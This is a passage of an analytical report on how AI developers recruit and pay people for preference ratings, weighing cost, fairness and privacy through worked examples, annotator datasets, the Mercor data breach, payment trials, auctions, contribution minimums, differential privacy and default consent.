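| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Median per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 67 |

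In PRISM and Community Alignment, the average contribution per annotator is close to the median, which suggests that no small group did most of the work. How concentrated the work is therefore depends partly on how a project recruits people and divides the tasks.

A few volunteers doing most of the work is not enough to show that the others are free-riding. OpenAssistant's reliance on a few power users fits the theory of public goods, but a few people also contributed a disproportionate share of Anthropic's data, even though everyone was paid.

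### A ten-person example

Suppose a developer needs five judgements on a sensitive question and can ask ten people. Eight belong to the majority and have a privacy cost of 1 each. The other two belong to a minority that the question concerns, and have a privacy cost of 4 each. The five people with the lowest costs all come from the majority, whereas a proportional group would include one person from the minority.

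| | The five cheapest people | A proportional group |
|---|---|---|
| Total privacy cost | 5 | 8 |
| Minority members included | 0 | 1 |
| Success | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy (share not contributing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fairness in a round (Gini coefficient) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Social welfare, if the result is worth 10 to each person | 9.5 | 9.2 |

The two groups score the same on the smart-city measures of privacy and fairness, but the group that excludes the minority scores higher on social welfare.

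Taking turns doesn't even out contributions when the same people always face high costs. If the high costs fell on two people chosen at random in each round, everyone would contribute about half the time, and the Gini coefficient of their total contributions would approach 0. This is why central optimisation was fair over time in the simulations. But membership of a minority doesn't change from round to round. With fixed costs, the eight majority members can share the work, each contributing in 62.5% of rounds, while the other two never contribute. The Gini coefficient then settles at 0.2, which supports Bennati and colleagues' warning about users whose circumstances differ persistently.

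A score of 0.2 also makes the exclusion look minor. When everyone else contributes equally, the Gini coefficient equals the share of people who never contribute, so excluding a smaller minority gives a fairer score. Leaving out 2 people in 100 would give a score of 0.02, which is almost perfect fairness.

Letting people decide for themselves whether to take part can exclude the same two minority members. If each judgement pays 2, all eight majority members gain by taking part, but the minority members do not. Paying everyone 4 would cover the minority members' costs, but five judgements would then cost 20 instead of 10. Paying 4 to one minority member and 2 to each of four majority members would bring the total to 12, but the developer would have to know who belonged to the minority.

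Proportional choice has a drawback too, because equal representation places a heavier burden on the minority unless higher pay makes up for it. Over many rounds, everyone contributes half the time, but minority members bear an average privacy cost of 2 per round, compared with 0.5 for majority members.

Real privacy costs depend on the question as well as the person, so a developer could give every annotator the same amount of work overall and still get no answers on a sensitive subject from the people who know most about it.

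### Recruiting for diversity

PRISM and Community Alignment both selected annotators centrally, but to balance their samples rather than to keep costs down. PRISM set up separate studies for 33 countries so that places with many active workers wouldn't dominate the sample. In Community Alignment, 2,215 annotators belong to groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each of its five countries. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, while Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on annotators' education and country.

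These projects show the opposite of the finding that central optimisation is less fair within a round than local strategies. In PRISM, central selection made the pool more balanced than self-selection would have, because most of the available workers outside the UK and the US were in Europe and North America. Whether central selection is fair therefore depends on the selector's goal. Even so, PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

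To test how the choice of participants affects the outcome, Kirk and colleagues drew groups of people, picked the AI model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited other people. Larger groups tended to choose better models for the population as a whole. In the US sample, 100 men tended to make a worse choice for the population than 100 representative people. A group of 100 white people tended to make a better choice on average, but it left non-white people worse off. That choice would have been an improvement under the smart-city measure of social welfare, which is also an average.

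Model rankings changed with participants' location too. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people varied a great deal. PRISM also asked participants to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where people's backgrounds probably matter more than for recipes or code.

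A more diverse pool changes whose preferences shape the compromise, but even a perfectly representative pool can't make one model suit everyone. For the US sample, the most popular model's answer had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among those shown.

A diverse pool of annotators also achieves little if the answers they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used an AI judge to pick the answers to PRISM's questions that best fitted a particular set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, then tuned other models on those choices. When the judge chose among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, tuning barely moved the models towards the chosen values. When it chose among answers written to reflect diverse values, the tuned models fitted the chosen values better than the untuned ones in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

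The judge's preferences were clear in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. The experiment doesn't measure how much a more diverse group of human annotators would change a model. But it shows that a pool's value depends heavily on which answers the annotators are given to judge, and they don't make that choice. In the smart-city model, by contrast, contributors bring their own data.

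### What annotators give up to get the work

Data vendors screen applicants, so, like the central program in the simulations, they collect information from people who never contribute. Only about 30,000 of Mercor's more than five million experts work in a given week, but the rest have presumably handed over at least a résumé. The privacy score of zero that Bennati and colleagues gave central optimisation is therefore probably a better guide than the score of about 0.99 that Mercor would get from a formula that counts those people as having disclosed nothing.

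Applicants bear this cost before they earn anything. Suppose applying has an expected privacy cost of $5 and one applicant in ten gets work. The total privacy cost per successful application is then $50, of which $45 falls on people who receive no pay.

The simulations also assume that the rest of the system protects users' privacy. Bennati and colleagues note that without this protection, comparing the strategies' effects on privacy wouldn't mean much. That protection failed at Mercor in March 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), an intruder accessed some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded people's personal information. Mercor offered the affected experts two years of free credit monitoring.

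The scale of the breach is unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data. The gang published samples, including two videos that appeared to show contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a law firm's page about the case, cites a complaint that gives a similar total:

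| Type of data | Alleged amount |
|---|---|
| Videos and identity checks, including interview recordings and government documents | About 3 terabytes |
| Source code and internal systems data | About 939 gigabytes |
| Candidates' records, including contact details and Social Security numbers | About 211 gigabytes |

Mercor (2026) announced in June that the sensitive information of "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts was affected, and that it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud. That subset could still include many people, since 1% of five million would be 50,000.

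If the complaint is right, most of the data came from interviews and identity checks rather than from annotators' judgements, so an annotator who rates only harmless poems would face the same risk as one who judges medical advice. People can't change their face as they would a leaked password, and credit monitoring does little to prevent the misuse of a video.

PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. Plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. They also allege that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the results with clients, a claim similar to the complaints about tracking on Outlier. Mercor denies the allegations and says it complies with the law, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup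 Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

The breach is a rough test of whether privacy risks drive paid contributors away. Mercor had nearly five million experts in June and more than five million in November, so there is no sign of a mass departure. But people who stop working may stay on the list, and those who need the money may keep working despite their concerns. Teiss reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, whereas Mercor claimed in June that all the leading AI developers had increased their work with it. Neither the number of experts nor the amount of work measures the privacy cost to the people whose data the intruder took.

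Some buyers do put an explicit price on private data. Law in Action quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Mercor offered people $100 for their Google Maps history, a much fuller record of their movements than the simulated drivers shared. The payment can compensate the seller, but not the friends and relatives whose homes appear in the history.

Recruiting for diversity further reduces annotators' privacy, because a developer has to ask people about themselves to check whether a pool is representative. PRISM links each rating to a profile that covers age, gender, ethnicity, religion and more. Suppose a project divides 300 people into two genders, five age groups, five ethnic groups and five religions. That makes 250 possible combinations, with an average of 1.2 people in each, so many participants would be the only person with their profile.

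Bennati and colleagues suggest that projects could replace their simple privacy measure with a stricter one, such as k-anonymity, which requires every profile to match at least *k* people. Projects can meet this requirement by publishing vaguer profiles, but that makes it harder to tell whose views the data reflects. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identities with codes, checked the data for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify participants. They still warn of privacy risks, especially because the conversations are sensitive.

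### Which trade-offs carry over

The simulations' results fare differently once the contributors are paid annotators.

| Result in the simulations | Does it hold for annotator pools? |
|---|---|
| Central choice gets what the service needs at the lowest cost | Yes, if the developer can tell which judgements would repeat others |
| Central choice exposes people who never contribute | Yes, through the screening of applicants |
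| Local choice protects privacy | Partly, because annotators can skip sensitive questions but not identity checks |
| More privacy means less fairness within a round | In a different form, because the developer needs personal details to check whom the pool represents |
| Central choice is less fair within a round | Not necessarily, because quotas can make a pool more representative |
| Central choice is fair over time | No, if the same people always have high costs |
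| Local choice sometimes leaves the service without enough data | Not in the same way, because a small shortfall does little harm and the developer can offer more money |

Bennati and colleagues advise using local strategies where privacy is a concern. In the ten-person example, this would protect the two minority members only by leaving them out, and the model would learn what the other eight prefer.

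## Ways to raise contributions and what each costs

The two minority members in the ten-person example stay out because they would lose more than they gain by giving a judgement. A developer could offer them more money, reduce what a judgement reveals, or make contributing a condition of using the service. These remedies address different reasons people don't contribute, and they bring in different people.

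### Paying for a contribution

Payment counters free-riding directly by giving people a private reason to contribute, and it can also compensate them for effort or loss of privacy. The closest evidence is a randomised trial with students at the University of Passau in the summer of 2020, reported in *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* (Fast and Schnurr, 2026). Germany had just launched the Corona-Warn-App, which recorded close contacts between phones to warn people who had been near someone infected. Like chatbot ratings, the data mostly helped other people.

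The main analysis covers 173 students who had a suitable phone but hadn't yet installed the app. They had to prove by webcam or screenshot that it was installed and recording.

| Offer | Students | Sharing data after 14 days | Sharing data after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52 | 19% | 17% |
| €10 at once for installing the app | 35 | About 40% | 20% |
| €10 after two weeks for keeping it switched on | 38 | 58% | 29% |

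Payment clearly worked for two weeks, but after eight months the differences were no longer statistically significant. About two in five of the unpaid installers had stopped sharing data by then, compared with almost four in five of those who had received €10 at once. Students who stopped mostly complained that the app needed Bluetooth all the time or that they saw little benefit in it.

The groups were too small to rule out a lasting effect, since the 29% and 17% are about 11 of 38 students and 9 of 52. If the percentages are accurate, the delayed payment cost about €15 for each additional person sharing data after two weeks and about €50 for each one after eight months. Most of the money went to people who would have shared anyway or who soon stopped.

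Payment also changed who took part. Unpaid installers described themselves as more altruistic than paid ones. In all groups, students who considered the data more sensitive were less likely to install the app, so a flat €10 payment still tended to miss people with strong privacy concerns.

AI developers have one advantage over the operators of a contact-tracing app. Contact tracing needs people to keep sharing data, whereas a rating remains useful after the rater leaves, at least until new models make it out of date. Paying for each rating therefore makes more sense than paying people once to sign up. However, ratings are harder to verify, because a screenshot can prove that someone installed an app, but nothing comparable proves that someone read two answers before choosing one.

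Fast and Schnurr also asked a separate group whether they would install the app without payment, but didn't ask them to install it. The proportion who said yes was 2.3 times the proportion of the unpaid group who installed it. Surveys that ask people whether they would donate ratings could overstate donations by just as much.

### When payment displaces goodwill

A small payment can reduce contributions if it takes away the satisfaction of giving. In the warm-glow version of the 100-user example, each unit given brings 0.2 of satisfaction and the total is 24. Suppose a developer adds a payment worth 0.05 per unit. If people's satisfaction is unaffected, the total rises to about 29. If the payment makes giving feel like a badly paid job and the satisfaction disappears, the total falls to about 13. The developer would then have to pay more than 0.2 per unit to raise the total above 24.

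The contact-tracing trial tested for this effect by letting a fourth group of students choose between keeping the €10 and giving it to charity. If money had undermined their motives, the charity option should have raised participation. It didn't, and only 12% of the group chose to donate.

Other studies, including one on donating genetic data, have found that payment does displace goodwill. Fast and Schnurr suggest an explanation based on an existing economic theory. Payment makes people's motives look ordinary, which takes away some of the reward for those who give to stand out but not for those who give to avoid looking selfish. Fast and Schnurr think that people installed the app to avoid stigma and that donating genetic data is more exceptional.

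By this reasoning, payment should do little harm to thumbs-up ratings, which earn no admiration. The risk is greater for demanding public work such as OpenAssistant's. Payment can also improve quality. In the ferry game, a small bonus brought in more accurate raters.

### Finding the right price with an auction

A developer that pays everyone the same amount will overpay some contributors and lose others. An auction can reveal what each person would accept. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them. A developer buying five judgements could reverse this by accepting the five lowest asking prices and paying each of those people the sixth-lowest. Someone who asked for more than their true cost would risk losing the work without raising their pay.

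*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) applied the idea to preference data, but the sellers in its scheme are language models that supply answers, not people who judge them. Four models answer the same request, and each declares the length of its answer, which the scheme uses as the measure of quality. The buyer takes the two answers with the longest declared lengths and pays for each at the shorter of those two lengths. If the models declare 300, 250, 180 and 120 words, the buyer takes the first two answers and pays for 250 words each.

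Under this rule, the runner-up can gain by overstating its declaration, because that declaration sets the price. Zhang and Duan argue that the rule makes honesty the best strategy, but a model that declared 290 words instead of 250 would receive more if the buyer didn't count the words. Paying both winners at the third-highest rate, 180 words, would remove this incentive.

The researchers treated GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, which cover four answers to each of about 64,000 requests, as honest declarations instead of running an auction. They compared training on auction-style pairs, made up of the best two answers, with the usual method of pairing the best answer with a random one of the other three. With a quarter of the data, the auction-style pairs produced a better model. With all of it, the usual pairs did better until the researchers gave more weight to pairs with a large difference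 in quality, which made the results about even. The auction-style pairs also came from a narrower range of models. These results concern which answers are worth buying, and don't show whether an auction would attract human contributors.

An auction among people would have a similar problem with diversity. In the ten-person example, the developer would buy all five judgements from the majority, for a total of 5. Reserving one of the five places for the minority and holding a separate auction for it would raise the total to 8. That is cheaper than the 12 in the earlier version with fixed payments, but the developer still has to know who belongs to the minority. The asking prices could also reveal private information. For example, asking four times the usual rate to judge answers about HIV could suggest that the person has a personal connection to the subject.

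### An all-or-nothing minimum

Chessa and Loiseau propose a way to reduce free-riding without paying contributors. Each person can contribute either nothing or at least a set minimum. Medical surveys already work roughly like this, since people can decline to take part but can't answer only one question.

In the 100-user example with equal costs, each user gives 0.1 and the total is 10. If the developer sets a minimum of 0.14, a user who gives that amount bears a cost of 0.14²/2, or 0.0098. Dropping out would reduce that user's benefit by ln(100/99), or 0.01005, which is slightly more. Everyone therefore stays, and the total rises to 14. All users are better off, because the benefit each gets from the others' extra contributions is far larger than the extra cost of their own.

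The highest minimum at which all users still contribute is about 0.142. Above that, users save more by leaving than they lose. At a minimum of 0.2, for example, each user loses 0.02 by contributing, so users leave until only 50 remain. Those 50 stay because, with so few contributors, each would lose 0.0202 by leaving.

| Minimum | Cost of giving it | Users who contribute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
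| None | 0.005 (for giving 0.1) | 100 | 10 |
| 0.14 | 0.0098 | 100 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The efficient total is 100, so even the best minimum closes less than 5% of the gap. Chessa and Loiseau work out in detail a case where people supply figures for an average, and there the best minimum improves precision by about 25% to 30% for a wide range of privacy costs.

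A minimum is riskier when users' privacy costs differ. Suppose again that half the users have sensitive conversations and a *c* of 4. Without a minimum, the total is 7.9. The highest minimum that keeps everyone in is now only about 0.058, which raises the total to 8.7. A minimum of 0.14 would drive out all 50 users with sensitive conversations and reduce the total to 7.1. A developer that set the minimum assuming equal privacy costs would get fewer ratings than with no minimum, and none from users with sensitive conversations, whose ratings were already the scarcest.

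The workable minimum also shrinks as the group grows. With 100 million identical users, it is about one rating per 7,000 conversations, compared with the one per 10,000 they would give without a minimum. Requiring one per 1,000 would make about 98% of them stop contributing. People who enjoy giving will accept a much higher minimum. In the warm-glow example with 100 users, a minimum of 0.44 keeps everyone contributing and raises the total from 24 to 44. Minimums therefore work best on people who already have some reason to contribute.

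Chessa and Loiseau can't rule out other equilibria in which some people give nothing, but they argue that people are more likely to settle on the one where everyone contributes. They left testing this on real people to future work.

ChatGPT's rating button already sets a kind of minimum contribution for people who have opted out of training, since they can't rate an answer without submitting the whole conversation. Letting them submit only the rating would lower that minimum, but a rating is much less useful to a developer without the text.

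### Adding noise to a vote

Randomised response reduces the privacy cost of a contribution instead of compensating for it. Survey researchers have used it since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing subjects. The contributor's own device sometimes reports the opposite of the true vote, so nobody can be sure what any one person chose. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the rule for a choice between two answers:

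P(reported vote = true vote) = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

As with preference privacy, a smaller ε gives more protection. At an ε of 1, the device reports the true vote about 73% of the time.

A developer that knows the rule can correct for the noise in a large group. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people prefer the rhyming goldfish poem. On average, the devices report about 439 of those votes correctly and change about 108 of the other 400 into votes for the same poem, so the developer sees about 546 votes for it, or 54.6%. The developer then subtracts the 26.9% chance of a false report and divides by 0.462, the difference between the chances of a true and a false report, to recover the original 60%.

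The correction divides by 0.462, which magnifies the random error. When opinion is evenly split, the developer therefore needs about 4.7 times as many votes (1/0.462²) for the same precision.

| ε | Chance of reporting the true vote | Protected votes needed to replace one ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 401 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 17 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 |

Privacy protection requires even more extra votes when people mostly agree. If 90% prefer the same answer, protection at an ε of 1 requires about 11 times as many votes as you would need without it.

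Protection at this level is therefore worthwhile only if it makes people vote nearly five times as often. The experiments on privacy and data sharing give little reason to expect such an increase. The largest effect in those experiments multiplied the odds of sharing by 3.5. Even if people rate sensitive conversations a quarter as often as others, closing that gap entirely would only quadruple those ratings. An ε of 2 is easier to justify, because a 70% to 75% increase in votes would make up for the noise.

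Protecting all of a person's votes is much harder than protecting a single vote, because the ε values of the votes add up. If someone makes 67 comparisons, the median in the Community Alignment dataset, and each has an ε of 1, the total is 67, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the total at 1, each vote could have an ε of only about 0.015, and the developer would need roughly 18,000 times as many votes.

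Adding noise to the vote also does not hide the request, so it would not help someone who has asked a chatbot about their own pregnancy.

### Private preference training

A developer can lose less information by adding the noise during training. Jiang and colleagues designed a version of DPO, the method that tunes a language model directly on preference pairs, to meet their definition of preference privacy. Each pair pushes the model towards the chosen answer with a strength between 0 and 1, which is larger when the model favours the rejected answer. Reversing the vote would reduce that number by exactly 1, so 0.5 would become -0.5, an equal push towards the other answer.

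Randomised response reverses 27% of votes at an ε of 1, so a vote that should push the model by 0.5 pushes it by only 0.23 on average. The model therefore learns less than it should, however many votes there are. Jiang and colleagues instead replace the 0.5 with 1.08 in 73% of cases and −1.08 in the other 27%, which keeps the average push at 0.5. Someone who sees the result can be no surer of the vote than under randomised response.

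The table shows how often three small language models favoured the answer people chose in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Guessing would score 50%, and ε is 1 for both private methods.

| Language model | No privacy | Randomised response | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 66.2% | 62.7% | 64.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 58.8% | 59.8% |

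For the first two models, the new method loses little more than one percentage point, about as much as results vary between training runs. For Pythia, it recovers only about a quarter of what randomised response loses.

This method protects the vote from people who study the trained model. The developer still receives the true vote, so contributors who distrust the company would have little reason to rate more. Randomised response on the user's device hides the vote from the developer too. The method also doesn't protect the request. When Jiang and colleagues tried a standard method that protects the whole record, Qwen2.5-3B scored only 55%, even with an ε of 16, and training took six times as long.

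*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* proposes adding privacy protection only while training the reward model, then tuning the language model on that reward model's scores. In tests on HH-RLHF, this worked better than earlier privacy-preserving methods.

In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained two language models to predict a group's typical answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and gender equality. Randomising the answers before training generally gave more accurate predictions than adding noise during training. But much of that advantage appears at values of ε so high that almost no noise is added. With four possible answers, randomised response would be expected to change fewer than one of the 1,500 training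 labels at an ε of 9, and more than half at an ε of 1. Each label also summarised many people's answers, so the results don't carry over directly to individual votes.

These studies measure what developers lose by protecting privacy, but none examined whether people would contribute more if they knew about the protection.

### Access in exchange for data

A developer can also require users to share data in exchange for access. In the WildChat project, described in a 2024 paper by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, researchers offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to the anonymous collection of their conversations. The project gathered a million conversations, which the researchers released as a dataset.

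Limiting chatbot access to people who share their data makes access a club good, which deals with free-riding by giving people an immediate private benefit from sharing. But WildChat collected conversations instead of votes, so a developer would still need someone to judge the answers. A site could ask for a vote before showing the next answer, but many people would probably click at random to continue.

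Free access appeals most to people who can't get the same thing elsewhere, so it becomes less appealing as companies offer better free chatbots. It also attracts mainly people who don't mind strangers reading their conversations, so even a million conversations may include few on sensitive subjects.

### Consent by default

The largest supply of data comes from people who never make an explicit choice. OpenAI has been able to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns the setting off. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether to allow training, in a window with permission already switched on. Both companies have made training opt-in for business customers. Neither company appears to have published how many people refuse.

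Without such figures, it is hard to say how willing users are. Suppose 20% of users would agree to training if asked, 20% would refuse, and 60% never open the settings. The company can train on conversations from 80% of users if the default is yes, but only 20% if it is no. Users' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference of 60 percentage points reflects inattention.

People don't always stick with defaults. Many students removed the Corona-Warn-App or switched it off, even though leaving it alone took less effort. But the app drained their batteries, which regularly reminded them it was there. Training on a conversation has no effect that the user notices, so users are probably much less likely to change a default that allows it.

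Collecting data by default can make it more representative, because it brings in busy and indifferent people who would never volunteer. It helps less with sensitive subjects if the people who discuss them are the ones who find the setting and switch it off. Everyone included still bears a privacy cost, and users who would have refused if asked bear it without being paid or even knowing about it.

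### Paying people to leave their data in

*The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying people to leave their data with a company that already holds it. European law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, but removing its influence from a trained model (machine unlearning) takes computing time and can make the model less accurate for everyone. The paper therefore treats leaving data in as a contribution to a public good.

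The company announces a low price per record and raises it step by step. At each price, users decide how many of their records to leave in, and the company stops when buying more is no longer worthwhile. It never has to ask how much anyone values privacy. In the basic version, a user who faces a price *B* withdraws

λ/B − 1

records, where λ is higher for people who value privacy more. Suppose two users have 6,000 records each and λ is 10 for one and 20 for the other. At a price of 0.005, they withdraw 1,999 and 3,999 records. At 0.01, they withdraw 999 and 1,999. The more private user still contributes less, but doubling the price brings in 2,000 more of that user's records and only 1,000 more of the other's.

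In a simulated mobile phone network, with ten users in most runs, the rising price achieved at least 99% of the overall benefit of a scheme in which the company knows everyone's preferences and offers each person a different price. That result depends on the company wanting more data than users will sell. In a case where users offered more than the company wanted, the rising price achieved only 61%, because the company couldn't tell whose data it would be least harmful to keep.

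Han and colleagues suggest that payment reduces free-riding, but their simulation is weak evidence for this. They expected users who care more about the model's accuracy to leave in more of their data, but those users left in 73% of their records, compared with 75% for users who care least. The researchers note that, with the settings they chose, accuracy mattered little compared with privacy.

Their simulated users also sell as soon as the price is acceptable. Real people who had seen the price rise before might wait for a higher one, and the researchers prove that someone who knew how the offer would change would do best to sell everything at a single, later price. The researchers also assume that people's concern for privacy stays the same, but a breach like Mercor's could change it suddenly.

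For preference data, the scheme would help a company keep ratings it already has, but it wouldn't persuade anyone to start rating. It also works only if the company can honour a refusal, which nobody can do for an open dataset such as OpenAssistant's once strangers have copied it.
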